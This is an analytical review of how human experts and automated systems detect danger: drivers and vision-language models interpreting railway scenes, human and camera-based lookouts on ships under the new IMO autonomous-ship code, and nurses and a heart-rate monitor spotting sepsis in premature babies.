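Müller and Schmidt recorded what drivers say they consider, but could not check the drivers' predictions because the images had no known outcomes. They did not analyse the danger ratings, which depended on the speed each driver imagined. Drivers sometimes drew different conclusions from the same cue. Accident research supports some cues, linking alcohol and people's behaviour before a collision to the risk of being hit. For most of the mental states that drivers infer, nobody has tested whether the inference is accurate.

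When a danger is rare, even a good warning sign will usually be a false alarm. Some drivers said that a hood worn in bright sunshine could make them suspect suicidal intentions. If one person in 100,000 on a platform were about to step in front of a train, and such people were 20 times as likely as others to be wearing a hood in the sun, only about one hooded person in 5,000 would be in danger. That might justify watching the person more closely, but not an emergency stop. The researchers did not code what drivers said they would do, such as braking or sounding the horn, so the interviews do not show how suspicious drivers must be before they act.

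The counts are also a poor measure of what matters most. Drivers may not mention something that is always important, such as speed, because it does not distinguish one image from another. They had to imagine how each scene could become more dangerous, so a remark that a person could walk towards the track may be a response to that task rather than a prediction.

More experienced drivers did not make more statements (correlation −0.03), but with only 33 drivers the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to +0.32. Drivers who have learned which cues matter might also mention fewer cues. The study had no comparison group of novices or passengers, so its results cannot separate professional skill from common sense. For example, most adults would probably connect a pram with a parent, but few would know which trains were due at a particular platform.

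### Why simple rules fail

Müller and Schmidt doubt that engineers could write the drivers' reasoning down as rules, because every simple rule they considered had exceptions. One rule is that an object on the track is more dangerous than one beside it, but several drivers worried more about a car approaching a level crossing than about one already on it, which would be gone before the train arrived. Another is that a large object is more dangerous than a small one, but some drivers took a small yellow object on the rail for a brake shoe, which could derail the train. A third is that more people mean more danger, but the image with the most people, the busy platform, had the lowest rating (1.9).

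*RailSafeNet* (Valach and Gruber, 2025) describes software for trams that finds the rails in a video, locates nearby objects and rates the risk by their distance from the rails. It measures that distance using the standard gap of 1,435 mm between the rails as a reference. The distance rule is easy to check and needs little labelled data, but it gives the same rating to a person waiting at the kerb and a person about to step off it.

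Distance and presence are better signs of danger in places where nobody should be than on a platform, where an alarm triggered by presence would sound all day. The International Railway Safety Council's *radbo camera surveillance on the swedish rail network* (2017) describes 15 cameras that a Swedish project installed, along with fencing, between Lund and Malmö to prevent suicides and trespassing. Thermal cameras trigger an alarm in the train control centre, where staff can point and zoom a second set of cameras to see what caused it. The machine only has to detect a presence, and staff interpret it.

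### Vision-language models on railway scenes

The usual alternative to writing rules is to train software on examples, but Müller and Schmidt see three problems with this. Camera images miss much of the context, such as a nearby hiking path or the season when people leave it to gather mushrooms. Researchers can rarely place obstacles on busy main lines, so they film them on branch lines, and the software may learn those surroundings instead. An image also cannot show that somebody is unable to hear the train. Müller and Schmidt argued in 2024 that drivers know such things from everyday interactions with the world, which AI systems do not have.

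Vision-language models weaken that last objection, because they learn from text as well as images, and people have written a great deal about prams, parents and hoods. Engineers can also give them some of the missing context in words, such as the timetable and storm warnings. In *Multi-modal Rail Crossing Safety Analysis* (2026), researchers gave models several kinds of information about level crossings and asked them to estimate each crossing's risk score. Further training on crossing data improved the estimates. However, the task did not test whether the models could predict what people in front of a train are about to do.

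In *RailVQA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the driver's task. They collected 10,000 still images and 584 short videos from the driver's viewpoint, and used an AI model to help write an open question and a multiple-choice question for each. They tested models alone and as part of a larger system, in which a small detector tracks objects, other software writes a log of their movements, and the model receives the log along with selected video frames. The table shows the results on videos. The last two columns are scores out of 100, and a high hallucination score means the model rarely described things that were not there.

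| Model | Set-up | Multiple-choice answers correct | Risk assessment | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | Alone | 67.2% | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | With detector and log | 75.4% | 55.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | Alone | 84.4% | 63.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | With detector and log | 84.9% | 68.1 | 81.2 |

The detector and log greatly reduced invented details but improved risk assessment by only one to four points. These scores don't measure how often the system detected danger. One AI model from the Qwen family drafted the questions and reference answers, and another graded the results, which may have favoured Qwen3-VL. The researchers checked all the video questions by hand, but no train drivers answered them. The videos come from *RailGoerl24* (2025), a German dataset, and show amateur actors pretending to be in danger.

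In one published example, the model correctly identified a bicycle lying across a rail after the detector had found nothing in 20 frames. But when the detector finds nothing, the system automatically adds a warning to the model's input that the detector often misses obstacles, "e.g., Bicycles, Rocks, Debris". Because this hint included the right answer, the example doesn't show that the model can recognize an unfamiliar hazard without help. In another example, the model's output described everyone in the log as moving consistently to the right, although the log printed with it includes at least one person moving left.

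The full system is also slow. With Qwen3-VL, it produced about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per second. An answer of 100 tokens, about the length of the published examples, would take nearly ten seconds, and a train at 100 km/h covers about 270 m in that time. Faster hardware or a one-word answer would reduce the delay.

*CogRail* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the driver's task into three questions: where an object is in relation to the track, whether its movement threatens the track, and how serious the threat is. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Without extra training, the best of five models was right 48.2% of the time overall, and none exceeded 45.1% on the movement question.

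After training on all three tasks together, the best model reached an F1 score of 76.1%. F1 combines the hit rate for each option with the share of the model's choices of that option that are right, and this score is the average over three options. Tian and colleagues present it as a threat score, but the options they list with it belong to the movement task. Their percentages imply that the test contained 92 objects. The model flagged 13 of the 23 with a threatening movement and 9 of the 69 others, a hit rate of 57%, a false alarm rate of 13% and a d′ of about 1.3. Before training, on a different set of objects, it had flagged 29 of 41 threatening movements and 37 of 72 others, a d′ of about 0.5. Training made the model better at telling the two apart but less likely to raise the alarm, and it still missed ten of the 23 threatening movements.

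The images put the models at a disadvantage because a single frame often does not show which way someone is walking, and the researchers had pasted in many of the objects from other photographs. The models in both benchmarks are also small, with at most 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and much weaker than the strongest models available in late 2026. The scores therefore show that small models are unreliable at interpreting railway scenes, but not how well the technology could do. No drivers took either test, so it is unclear from the scores whether they would do better.

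### How people judge a detector that misses someone

Even if a railway uses software only to detect people, someone has to decide whether it does this well enough. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied how people make that judgement in three experiments, each with 33 laypeople. Participants saw 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red patches over everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the patches by hand to control the mistakes. Participants rated the system from 0 to 100, after an instruction video had told them that it could only detect people, not judge danger.

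In the first experiment, participants gave the system an average rating of 95.0 when it found everyone, 66.2 when it missed someone who was hard to see and 53.9 when it missed someone in plain view. The missed person's position affected ratings more than anything else. When the person was hard to see, the average was 36.3 if they were on the track and close to the train, but 81.9 if they were far away and off the track. Participants were therefore judging the system partly on danger, which they knew it could not assess.

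Müller treats this as a possible problem for safety audits, because evaluators may mark a component down for failing at a task it was not assigned. But the participants' instinct also has some merit. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 people, with 990 safely off the track and 10 on it. If it detects 99% of the first group and half of the second, its overall hit rate is 98.5%, which hides its failure to detect half the people on the track. Auditors could avoid both problems by reporting separate hit rates for people on the track, beside it and farther away.

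Participants were much less sensitive to false alarms than to misses. In the second experiment, their ratings averaged 78.8 when the system marked an object as a person and 65.3 when it missed someone. In the first, some even praised the system for marking people they could not see themselves. A railway would have to take false alarms more seriously, since each one might stop a train. Ratings also depended on whether participants judged a whole sequence or its individual images. When the system missed someone in plain view, they gave the whole sequence 53.9, but their ratings of its ten images averaged 69.0.

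When they explained their ratings, these laypeople often mentioned where a person was, but rarely what the person might do next. The drivers in the interviews talked about both. That could be a sign of expertise, but the laypeople were rating a detector, while the drivers were rating danger. The image set was also small, and people far away were usually both safer and harder to see. Railway staff and AI engineers might give quite different ratings.

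### Faults that drivers hear, feel and smell

Photographs capture only what a driver can see. *The use of human senses by train drivers to detect abnormalities* (Jansson, Fröidh and Olsson, 2023) examined train dispatchers' written descriptions of disruptions to find out how drivers had noticed that something was wrong. Drivers used sight most often, but they also used hearing, smell and the ability to feel touch and vibration. Jansson's thesis, *Challenges with Driverless and Unattended Train Operations* (2023), which includes this work, identifies six kinds of task that drivers perform when something unplanned happens: detecting abnormalities (the most common), reporting, inspecting, adjusting, managing passengers and responding to train orders.

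These records contain the faults that drivers noticed and that disrupted traffic. Faults that drivers missed would appear only if somebody else found them, and a strange noise that turned out not to be a fault might not appear at all. The records therefore show that drivers use four senses, but not the hit rate or false alarm rate for any of them.

Engineers have at least a partial substitute for each sense:

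| Sense | Example of a fault | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | A branch hanging from the overhead line | Cameras and lidar |
| Hearing | The regular thump of a wheel with a flat spot | Strain gauges on the rail, or microphones beside it |
| Touch | A jolt where the track has shifted | Accelerometers on the train |
| Smell | An overheated brake | Infrared temperature sensors, or smoke detectors |

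A sensor can be much better than a driver at detecting faults that engineers know in advance. A driver at the front of a long freight train has little chance of smelling or hearing a hot bearing near the back, whereas an infrared detector beside the track can measure every bearing that passes, but only at that spot. One Swedish freight train derailed because of an overheated bearing about 85 km after passing a detector that had found no alarming temperature, and 9 km before the next detector. The driver had not stopped the train in time either. Sensors on each wagon would close such gaps, but a railway would have to fit and maintain them on the whole fleet.

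Sensors also produce false alarms. *Experimental investigation of EM noise environment* examines two detector sites in northern Sweden, one that uses strain gauges to find flat wheels and one with infrared detectors. The researchers studied the sites partly because detector systems had registered axles and trains that did not exist. They measured electromagnetic noise at the sites as a possible cause.

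Jansson's thesis concludes that driverless trains will need on-board sensors, but that the real challenge is processing all their data into an accurate assessment of the fault. A temperature sensor responds only to heat, while a driver who knows how a train normally sounds can notice that a noise is wrong without knowing its cause. Software could learn a train's normal sound and flag departures from it, but many odd noises are harmless, and it would have the same difficulty as the driver in telling which ones matter.

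A trackside alarm still creates work for the driver. According to the thesis, freight trains are ten times as likely as passenger trains to set one off, and alarms are more frequent in colder regions in winter. A railway that removed the driver from a freight train in the far north would therefore lose the person on board who responds to alarms, where they are most common.

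## Ships: the human lookout and the electronic lookout

Ships in open water mostly lack the protection of signals, which keep trains apart even when a driver sees nothing. Rule 5 of the 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) therefore requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", to make a full appraisal of the situation and the risk of collision. Those means now include radar, electronic charts and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and course.

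*Electronic Outlook* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), a report for the Danish Maritime Authority by engineers and human-factors specialists, describes how much a lookout's job involves. A lookout watches for other ships, emergencies and pollution, and listens for fog signals and radio calls. Lookouts also monitor their own performance, for example by allowing for glare or tiredness. On many ships the navigator does all this while checking the engines and dealing with passengers.

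Experienced navigators know where to look before a ship appears. The ferry *Pernille*, which sails between Elsinore and Helsingborg, crosses a shipping lane that the headland at Kronborg Castle partly hides from sight and radar. Her navigator knew that large, fast ships could come out from behind the headland, so he watched it and the AIS display although no ship was in sight.

The Danish authority wanted to know whether sensors and software could match the average human lookout. If they could, the crew might leave the bridge unattended for a while in light traffic. People are also likely to keep a poor lookout on long, quiet watches. MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026) cites the 2025 annual report of Britain's marine accident investigators, who found no sign that serious collisions between merchant ships were becoming rarer. The investigators warned that people are poor monitors and find other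 things to do when they have too little to occupy them.

### The Danish comparison

In the summer of 2018, navigators on Danish ferries wore eye-tracking glasses while they worked. A camera in the glasses filmed the view ahead, and infrared sensors followed the navigator's eyes. Software recorded a fixation whenever the eyes rested on one spot for at least 100 milliseconds. The researchers treated the first fixation on a ship or buoy as the moment the navigator observed it.

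A platform on the ferry carried two colour cameras, two monochrome cameras, a thermal camera, radar and an AIS receiver, all facing forward. The comparison used only the colour pictures. The researchers ran them through Mask R-CNN, a neural network that finds and labels objects in an image and marks which pixels belong to each. The network had already been trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and the researchers trained it further on 406 pictures in which they had outlined every buoy and ship by hand. They kept another 111 for testing. They ran the network after the voyages, so the results do not include any delay from processing pictures live.

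On average, the network detected and labelled an object 24 seconds before the navigator first fixated on it. A ferry travelling at 12 knots covers about 150 m in that time. The average lead was 30 seconds for ships and 11 seconds for buoys, but it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 seconds. If the differences follow the normal curve that the researchers fitted to them, the navigator looked at about 28% of the objects before the network detected them.

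The researchers tested the network's accuracy separately, on single pictures:

| Object | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby buoys | 47 | 0 |
| Nearby ships | 83 | 0 |
| Distant buoys | 28, one of them labelled as a ship | 54 |
| Distant ships | 51 | 0 in the results table, about a third according to the text |

The contradiction over distant ships matters because a ship that the network detects late is more dangerous than a buoy. The conclusions of the report and of a shorter conference paper, *Outlook for Navigation* (Blanke, Hansen and colleagues, 2019), also mention only one missed detection, which is inconsistent with 54 missed buoys. The result for nearby objects is clearer, but even with no misses among 130 objects, the true miss rate could be about 2%.

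The researchers judged whether objects were near or far without measuring the distance, but they did measure each object's size in the picture. Detection improved sharply above about 450 pixels, the area of a square 21 pixels across, and the network found everything larger than 2,500 pixels. Blanke and colleagues point out that approaching objects grow in the picture and that the network eventually detects them. They also cite earlier work in which a method designed for tiny objects could detect an inflatable boat covering only five pixels.

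The network also reported 34 ships and 6 buoys that did not exist, more than one false detection for every three pictures. It mistook clouds and distant land for ships. Tracking software like that on the Dutch train at Hengelo could discard a brief false detection, but land can look like a ship for minutes. The researchers suggest finding the horizon in each picture and ignoring any ships detected above it.

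### What a fixation leaves out

A fixation shows where someone looked, but not what they understood. A navigator can look straight at a ship without realising that it is on a collision course. Blanke and colleagues did not study how navigators interpreted what they saw, or whether they chose the right action.

A navigator who never fixated on a buoy may still have seen it from the corner of an eye, or known from the chart that it was there and judged it irrelevant. The glasses could not show which symbol on the radar or chart display a navigator was looking at, so someone who had followed a ship on radar for five minutes would count as noticing it only when they looked up. Some of the 24-second lead may reflect what navigators chose to look at first, rather than what they were able to see.

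Experience changes where navigators look. In an earlier study that Blanke and colleagues cite, Forsman and colleagues tracked the eyes of 16 novice and experienced drivers of fast boats. Novices looked more at nearby objects and electronic displays, while experts looked farther away and mostly outside the boat. An expert who leaves a harmless nearby buoy until last would get a poor time for that buoy in the Danish comparison. The navigator who watched the empty headland at Kronborg would get no credit, because there was no object to time.

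The timing also covers only objects that both the network and the navigator registered, so it gives no hit rate for navigators, and there is no count of their false alarms. Without these, nobody can calculate d′ for the navigators or check whether the network was faster partly because it had a laxer criterion. A network lax enough to label clouds as ships will probably also label some real ships early.

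The researchers counted the time left to react as the time from first detection until the object left the cameras' view. They judged this adequate for both the navigator and the network. But a ship has to turn or slow down well before it meets an obstacle, so this measure overstates the lead time.

The network is now outdated, and newer software would probably do better on the same pictures, but it would not solve the problems with fixations. To compare lookouts fairly, researchers could ask navigators to report each object aloud, with its bearing and whether it matters, then check their reports and the software's against an independent record of everything on the water.

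### Small craft, fog, darkness and debris

An electronic lookout would help most with things that radar and AIS miss. Blanke and colleagues list kayaks, boats without a radar reflector or AIS transmitter, and containers that have fallen overboard. Their network had only two labels, ship and buoy, so it could report a floating container only by mislabeling it as one of them.

In a more recent trial, Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, assessed Orca AI's camera system on a working container ship during a five-day, 828-nautical-mile voyage from Gioia Tauro in Italy to Marsaxlokk in Malta. According to SWZ Maritime's *LR assesses AI navigation tech in live trial* (2026), the route included the Strait of Messina and a crowded anchorage, and the assessors compared the system with radar, AIS and the crew's watchkeeping. The system detected close-range targets with weak signatures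 that the traditional systems did not always show.

This is good evidence that cameras add something to radar and AIS, but weaker evidence that they could replace a lookout, because we can't tell from the extra detections alone how many objects the cameras missed. Five days is also a short time to meet rare hazards. If a ship met dangerous debris once every 100 days on average, it would have about a 95% chance of meeting none in five days.

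Fog remains difficult for cameras. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review published in November, explains why small and distant objects are hardest to detect. A neural network repeatedly shrinks its internal version of a picture as it analyzes it, and small objects can disappear. The network's earlier layers keep more detail, but waves, reflections and rain easily disturb them. The review recommends combining cameras with infrared, radar and lidar.

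At night, thermal cameras have a clear advantage over ordinary ones. When the Danish team took pictures an hour after sunset, a cargo ship's lights were easy to confuse with lights on the shore in the ordinary camera's pictures, while the thermal camera showed the ship's outline plainly. But thermal cameras cannot distinguish the red, green and white of navigation lights, which navigators use to tell which way another ship is heading. The Danish team did not run its network on thermal pictures or use the eye-tracking glasses after dark, so it could not compare the network with navigators at night.

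*4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) describes a contest that tests software on thermal pictures from German, British and Dutch waters. Entrants train their software on 704 pictures and submit results for 381 others whose correct labels they cannot see. The organisers rank entries by average precision, which combines how many objects the software finds with how many of its detections are real. Software also scores higher if it draws a close-fitting box around each object.

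A lookout has different priorities, since a loose box around a kayak is far better than none. The Danish network's average precision was only 62.7%, yet it found every nearby ship and buoy. Blanke and colleagues considered average precision of little use for navigation, where the software has to find every object that might be a danger. The contest also has only two labels, "vessel" and "navigational object", and neither covers a drifting tree trunk.

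Manufacturers have also tested complete navigation systems. MarineLink reports that Anschütz ran its collision-avoidance system through more than 250 scenarios in busy, narrow waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and that the company called the results excellent. Robosys Automation asked people to distinguish its software's routes from those of human navigators in a simulator, and the software's choices fell in the middle of the human range. Such tests can show that software steers sensibly around ships it knows about, but they provide little information about objects it fails to detect.

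### Whether "equivalent or better" can be tested

Regulators generally expect automation to be at least as safe as the people it replaces. One way to apply this standard is to test each function separately. Engineers would specify what a lookout has to detect, at what distance and in what weather, and then test whether the machine does it as well as a person. Tagiew and Balaji propose a similar approach for train drivers. The Finnish research centre VTT has drawn up requirements of this kind for an electronic lookout, supported by measurements from the shore at the Harmaja pilot station in February and March 2023.

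This approach is more practical than waiting for collisions, because testers can place a dinghy at a known distance a hundred times. It also exposes human weaknesses that a general appeal to experience would hide. ABB's 2021 article *Electronic lookout for increased ship safety* notes that human performance varies with health, alertness, mood and time of day, and suggests that the "equal or better" comparison might be starting to favour automation for the role of lookout.

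Kalevi Tervo, who co-wrote that article and leads ABB's work on autonomous ships, now doubts that the comparison makes sense for individual functions. He told MarineLink that people and automation are so different that the standard "loses its meaning" at that level. He argues that automated systems always work within fixed limits, while a person's limits are harder to define. A human lookout also performs tasks that nobody wrote down, and may decide that the officer needs to know something that isn't on any checklist.

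Douglas Owen, a human-factors consultant who worked with Tervo on a Finnish research project, says the people on a bridge share an understanding of the planned route, the forecast and the traffic ahead. If a problem takes up the officer's attention, the lookout may step in to keep the ship safe. A test that counted the boats the lookout reported would not measure this.

Tervo is right that matching a person's hit rate would not make a machine an equivalent member of the crew, but the hit rate still matters. If an electronic lookout misses more kayaks than a person does at the same false alarm rate, a shipowner needs to know that, whatever else the person contributes. ABB develops electronic lookouts, so it has a commercial interest in how regulators frame the test.

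Comparing whole ships, rather than testing separate functions, would capture teamwork and unwritten tasks but take a very long time. If conventional ships had one serious collision per 1,000 ship-years, a fleet with electronic lookouts would have to operate for about 3,000 ship-years without one to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse. Regulators therefore have to rely largely on tests of separate functions and ask what each test leaves out.

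Tervo's own proposal avoids the hardest cases. He sees an "automation sweet spot" in good weather on the open sea, when little is changing, people get bored and the crew could use the rest. According to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), four organisations agreed in June 2026 to study this arrangement for a very large ore carrier, whose crew would leave the bridge only under defined low-risk conditions, such as an ocean passage. Low traffic means fewer hazards, but those that remain may include unlit boats and debris, which AIS does not show and radar may miss.

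### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July and applies to cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to gather experience with the code, adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring that version into force in January 2032.

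The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (IMO, 2026) requires autonomous ships to comply with COLREG, so Rule 5 still applies, and it has no separate rule for electronic lookouts. It also requires an autonomous navigation system to maintain "adequate situational awareness", which in the code covers all three of Endsley's levels. This requirement goes well beyond what the Danish network did, but the code sets no minimum detection range, hit rate or false alarm rate.

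The code's standard is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". Its approval process covers the whole ship and includes tests of individual systems, and a risk assessment of one function has to cover the effects on others. The process can therefore address Tervo's objection while still testing single functions. National authorities will have to decide how good a lookout must be.

Each ship also needs defined limits for safe operation, which may cover visibility, wave height and the number of other ships nearby. The system has to recognise when the ship is going outside these limits and alert people, and the ship must be able to enter a planned safe state. This should work for fog or heavy traffic, which designers can anticipate and sensors can measure. It offers less protection against an unfamiliar hazard. A half-sunken container on a clear day breaches none of these limits,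 so the system could miss it without raising an alert.

A human master must be in charge of the ship, on board or ashore, and remote operators may keep the watch. Crew and operators must always be ready to take over from the automation. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, a legal analysis of a late draft of the code, Friedman (2026) argues that this requirement seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

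The code requires "ample time" for a person to understand the situation before taking control, so on an unattended bridge an electronic lookout has to detect a danger early enough for someone to reach the controls, work out what is happening and act. In the Danish study, most of the objects were noticed less than 200 seconds before they passed the ferry. An officer who needed five minutes to get to the bridge and assess the traffic would have arrived too late for them, even with the network's earlier warning. Those ferries were in narrow coastal waters. An ocean passage should allow earlier warning of large ships, but not necessarily of small boats that the cameras can detect only at close range.

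## Infection in premature babies: what nurses notice and what a heart-rate monitor notices

Nurses who care for very premature babies often see sepsis, or bloodstream infection, whereas a ship's lookout may never meet a half-sunken container in a whole career. In one large American trial, about a quarter of babies who weighed under 1,500 g at birth had at least one confirmed infection. Nurses also find out whether their suspicions were right, because a laboratory tries to grow bacteria from the baby's blood. Kahneman and Klein use a nurse's sense that a baby is ill as an example of an intuition that there is good reason to trust. Early signs very probably exist, and an experienced nurse has seen enough sick babies to learn them.

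The early signs are slight, though, and each has harmless causes. By the time the illness is unmistakable, it is often severe.

### Two nurses and one baby

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) studied how nurses in newborn intensive care spot infections in premature babies. Klein and colleagues retell one of their cases in *Problem detection*. An experienced nurse was supervising a new nurse who had nearly finished her orientation. Towards the end of a shift, the experienced nurse noticed a baby as she walked past his incubator. His colour was off, his skin was mottled and his belly was slightly rounded. His chart showed that his temperature had fallen over four readings in a row. His heel was still bleeding from a blood test several minutes earlier. When she asked the new nurse how the baby was doing, the new nurse said he seemed kind of sleepy.

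The experienced nurse fetched the doctor at once and told him they were "in big trouble". He started antibiotics and ordered blood cultures for the baby, who was developing sepsis.

The new nurse had noticed the sleepiness, recorded the falling temperature and turned up the heat in the incubator, because she thought the baby was getting cold. Klein and colleagues think she could probably have told mottled skin from normal skin if asked. But she lacked a mental picture of sepsis that connected the skin, temperature, sleepiness and bleeding.

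### Drawing out cues that nurses could not name

Kahneman and Klein report that nurses could detect infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. The interviewers therefore asked each nurse to choose one incident, rather than asking for general rules. They built a timeline of the incident and asked what information she was using at each point. The nurses described a range of cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had yet described. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so they could have counted as reassuring on a warning score designed for adult wards.

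Nurses at a different hospital later confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. Their agreement makes it less likely that the cues were beliefs held only in one unit, but it does not show how often a mottled baby turns out to be infected.

Militello (1995) used the same interview method in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* to study how nurses assess necrotising enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that killed 20% to 40% of those who developed it. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 with one to three years in newborn intensive care, and divided their accounts into 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed. Two raters separately coded a sample of these points and agreed well on which cues were present and how worried the nurse was, a check that the study of fire officers lacked.

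The textbooks of the time mostly listed signs in the abdomen and gut, without separating early signs from late ones. The nurses also watched the rest of the baby. At the third of four levels of concern, they mentioned a change in colour in 26% of assessments and a change in activity in 26%, and some assessments may have included both. They also cited something they could only call the look of the baby. Almost every early sign appears at some point in a healthy baby's stay, so the nurses checked the chart for a harmless explanation and then watched for the other signs they would expect if the baby had the disease.

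Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups. Five nurses are too few to rule out a difference, but she suggests that two years may be enough to learn these strategies. If so, the gap between the two nurses at the incubator may close fairly early in a career. This would fit a job with frequent practice and reliable feedback.

Neither set of interviews provides a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Militello asked nurses for hunches that proved wrong and for cases they had missed, but one example of each doesn't show how common they are. Perkins, Brandon and Kahn (2022) had noticed that staff in their own unit were detecting and treating these infections late, so they developed an assessment tool for the unit.

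### Seeing the cue and seeing the problem

Klein and colleagues use the two nurses to argue against the threshold model, in which small discrepancies add up. Cowan, who proposed the model in 1986, treated a problem as a gap between what is happening and what is wanted. The new nurse found such a gap when the baby was colder than she wanted, and she closed it by adding heat. Klein and colleagues instead stress the gap between what is happening and what the person expects. A nurse who expects a baby in a warm incubator to hold its temperature will ask why this one has not.

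They also suggest that in subtle cases, noticing the cue and realising that there is a problem may be one mental event. On this account, the experienced nurse immediately saw the mottled skin as a sign of a baby in trouble, without first considering what it might mean and deciding to investigate. This raises an old puzzle, which they credit to the philosopher Høffding, about how anyone can recognise a thing before knowing what it is. They answer that the cue and the new understanding can arrive together, as long as the person already has the right alternative in mind. Being on the alert for problems also helps, and in about half of the nurses' incidents they reviewed, the nurse was already suspicious.

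The case supports this less firmly than they imply. They write in one passage that the nurse detected the problem at first glance, but in another that the mottled skin only made her more alert and that she had to connect it to other signs before she detected it. The second version is close to adding up evidence. Militello's nurses came even closer to counting. One or two early bowel signs made them suspicious, and when they saw two or more along with signs of infection, they usually went to a doctor or the nurse in charge. But a nurse can count only the signs she already recognises as belonging to the disease.

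Another incident shows how hard it is to tell insight from stubbornness. A large newborn was pale, sweating and shaky, which made her nurse suspect low blood sugar. A test strip gave a reading between 45 and 90, and only a reading below 45 would have been critical. The nurse repeated the test several times, doubted the strips and her own technique, and finally asked a laboratory worker to run a proper test, which gave a result of 25.

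The nurse explained away a reassuring result, which looks like expertise here because she was right. Klein and colleagues call much the same behaviour fixation when the person turns out to be wrong. The nurse protected this baby by looking for independent evidence rather than simply trusting her hunch.

### How the heart-rate monitor works

An ordinary bedside monitor displays the baby's average heart rate and sounds an alarm if it crosses a limit. The average is nearly useless for detecting infection. In the large trial, it rose only from 159 to 160 beats per minute in the hours around diagnosis, according to *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis*.

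A healthy baby's heart constantly speeds up and slows down a little. Early in an infection, this variation often shrinks, and brief slowdowns interrupt the steadier rhythm. This may be because the vagus nerve, which slows the heart, is responding to inflammation, but the mechanism is not known.

The HeRO monitor, made by Medical Predictive Science Corporation, calculates a risk score from these changes:

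1. It takes the intervals between heartbeats from the existing bedside monitor. At 160 beats per minute, they average 375 milliseconds.
2. It calculates their standard deviation, which is small when the rhythm is flat.
3. It calculates their sample asymmetry, which compares unusually long intervals with unusually short ones and so picks up brief slowings.
4. It calculates their sample entropy, a measure of irregularity. The software finds pairs of short runs of beats that match closely, and counts how many still match when each run is one beat longer. If B pairs match at first and A still match afterwards, sample entropy is −ln(A/B), which is low for a repetitive rhythm.
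5. A logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, gives the chance that staff will diagnose sepsis in the next 24 hours. The monitor displays this as a multiple of the average risk.

In outline, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the three measures and the weights b estimated from earlier patients,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

score = p / average risk

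The standard deviation alone may not distinguish a sick baby from a healthy one, because slowings of the heart increase it. Suppose a healthy baby's heartbeat intervals have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. A sick baby's intervals might have a standard deviation of only 5 milliseconds outside the slowings, with the 2% of intervals that fall within slowings being 100 milliseconds longer than the rest. The sick baby's overall standard deviation is then also about 15 milliseconds, but the asymmetry of its intervals distinguishes it from the healthy baby.

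The regression adds up weighted evidence, much as Cowan supposed people do. Its designers had already decided what to measure and fitted the weights to babies whose outcomes they knew, so it works without a concept of what a septic baby looks like.

Even after a high score, a confirmed infection within the next day is unlikely. Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, put the average risk of confirmed sepsis in the next 24 hours at 0.62%. A score of 4 means four times the average risk, or about 2.5%, so about 39 of every 40 such readings would not be followed by a confirmed infection within a day. Across two million readings, the predicted risks agreed well with the observed ones, so the score is a fair guide to how worried to be. But a unit that gave antibiotics whenever the score reached 4 would treat many uninfected babies.

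### The trial

Moorman and colleagues tested whether seeing the score helps. Between 2004 and 2010, they randomly assigned 3,003 babies with birth weights under 1,500 g, in nine American intensive care units, to two groups. Every baby had ordinary monitoring and a HeRO monitor, but staff could see the score for only one group. The display updated hourly and included a graph of the past five days. Staff had learned that a rising score should prompt them to examine the baby and consider blood tests. The developers stress in *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine* that there were no alarms, thresholds or compulsory actions.

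| | Score displayed | Score hidden | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive and off a ventilator, out of 120 (main outcome) | 95.9 | 93.6 | 0.08 |
| Deaths | 8.1% | 10.2% | 0.04 |
| Deaths, birth weight under 1,000 g | 13.2% | 17.6% | 0.02 |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first confirmed infection | 10.0% | 16.1% | 0.01 |
| Blood cultures for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.05 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.7 | 15.0 | 0.31 |

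The reduction in deaths amounts to one life saved for every 48 babies monitored. The increase in testing looks modest. Babies spent an average of 61 days in the study, so 0.2 more cultures per month is about 0.4 per baby, or roughly 20 for each death avoided. If the small increase in antibiotic use was real, it adds about 34 days of treatment per death avoided.

The timing of the deaths suggests that the monitor prevented deaths related to infection, as its designers intended. The group with the display had 30 fewer deaths overall, including 25 fewer in the month after a first confirmed infection. The two groups had similar numbers of infected babies (358 and 379), so the display does not seem to have lowered the death rate among infected babies merely by uncovering milder cases.

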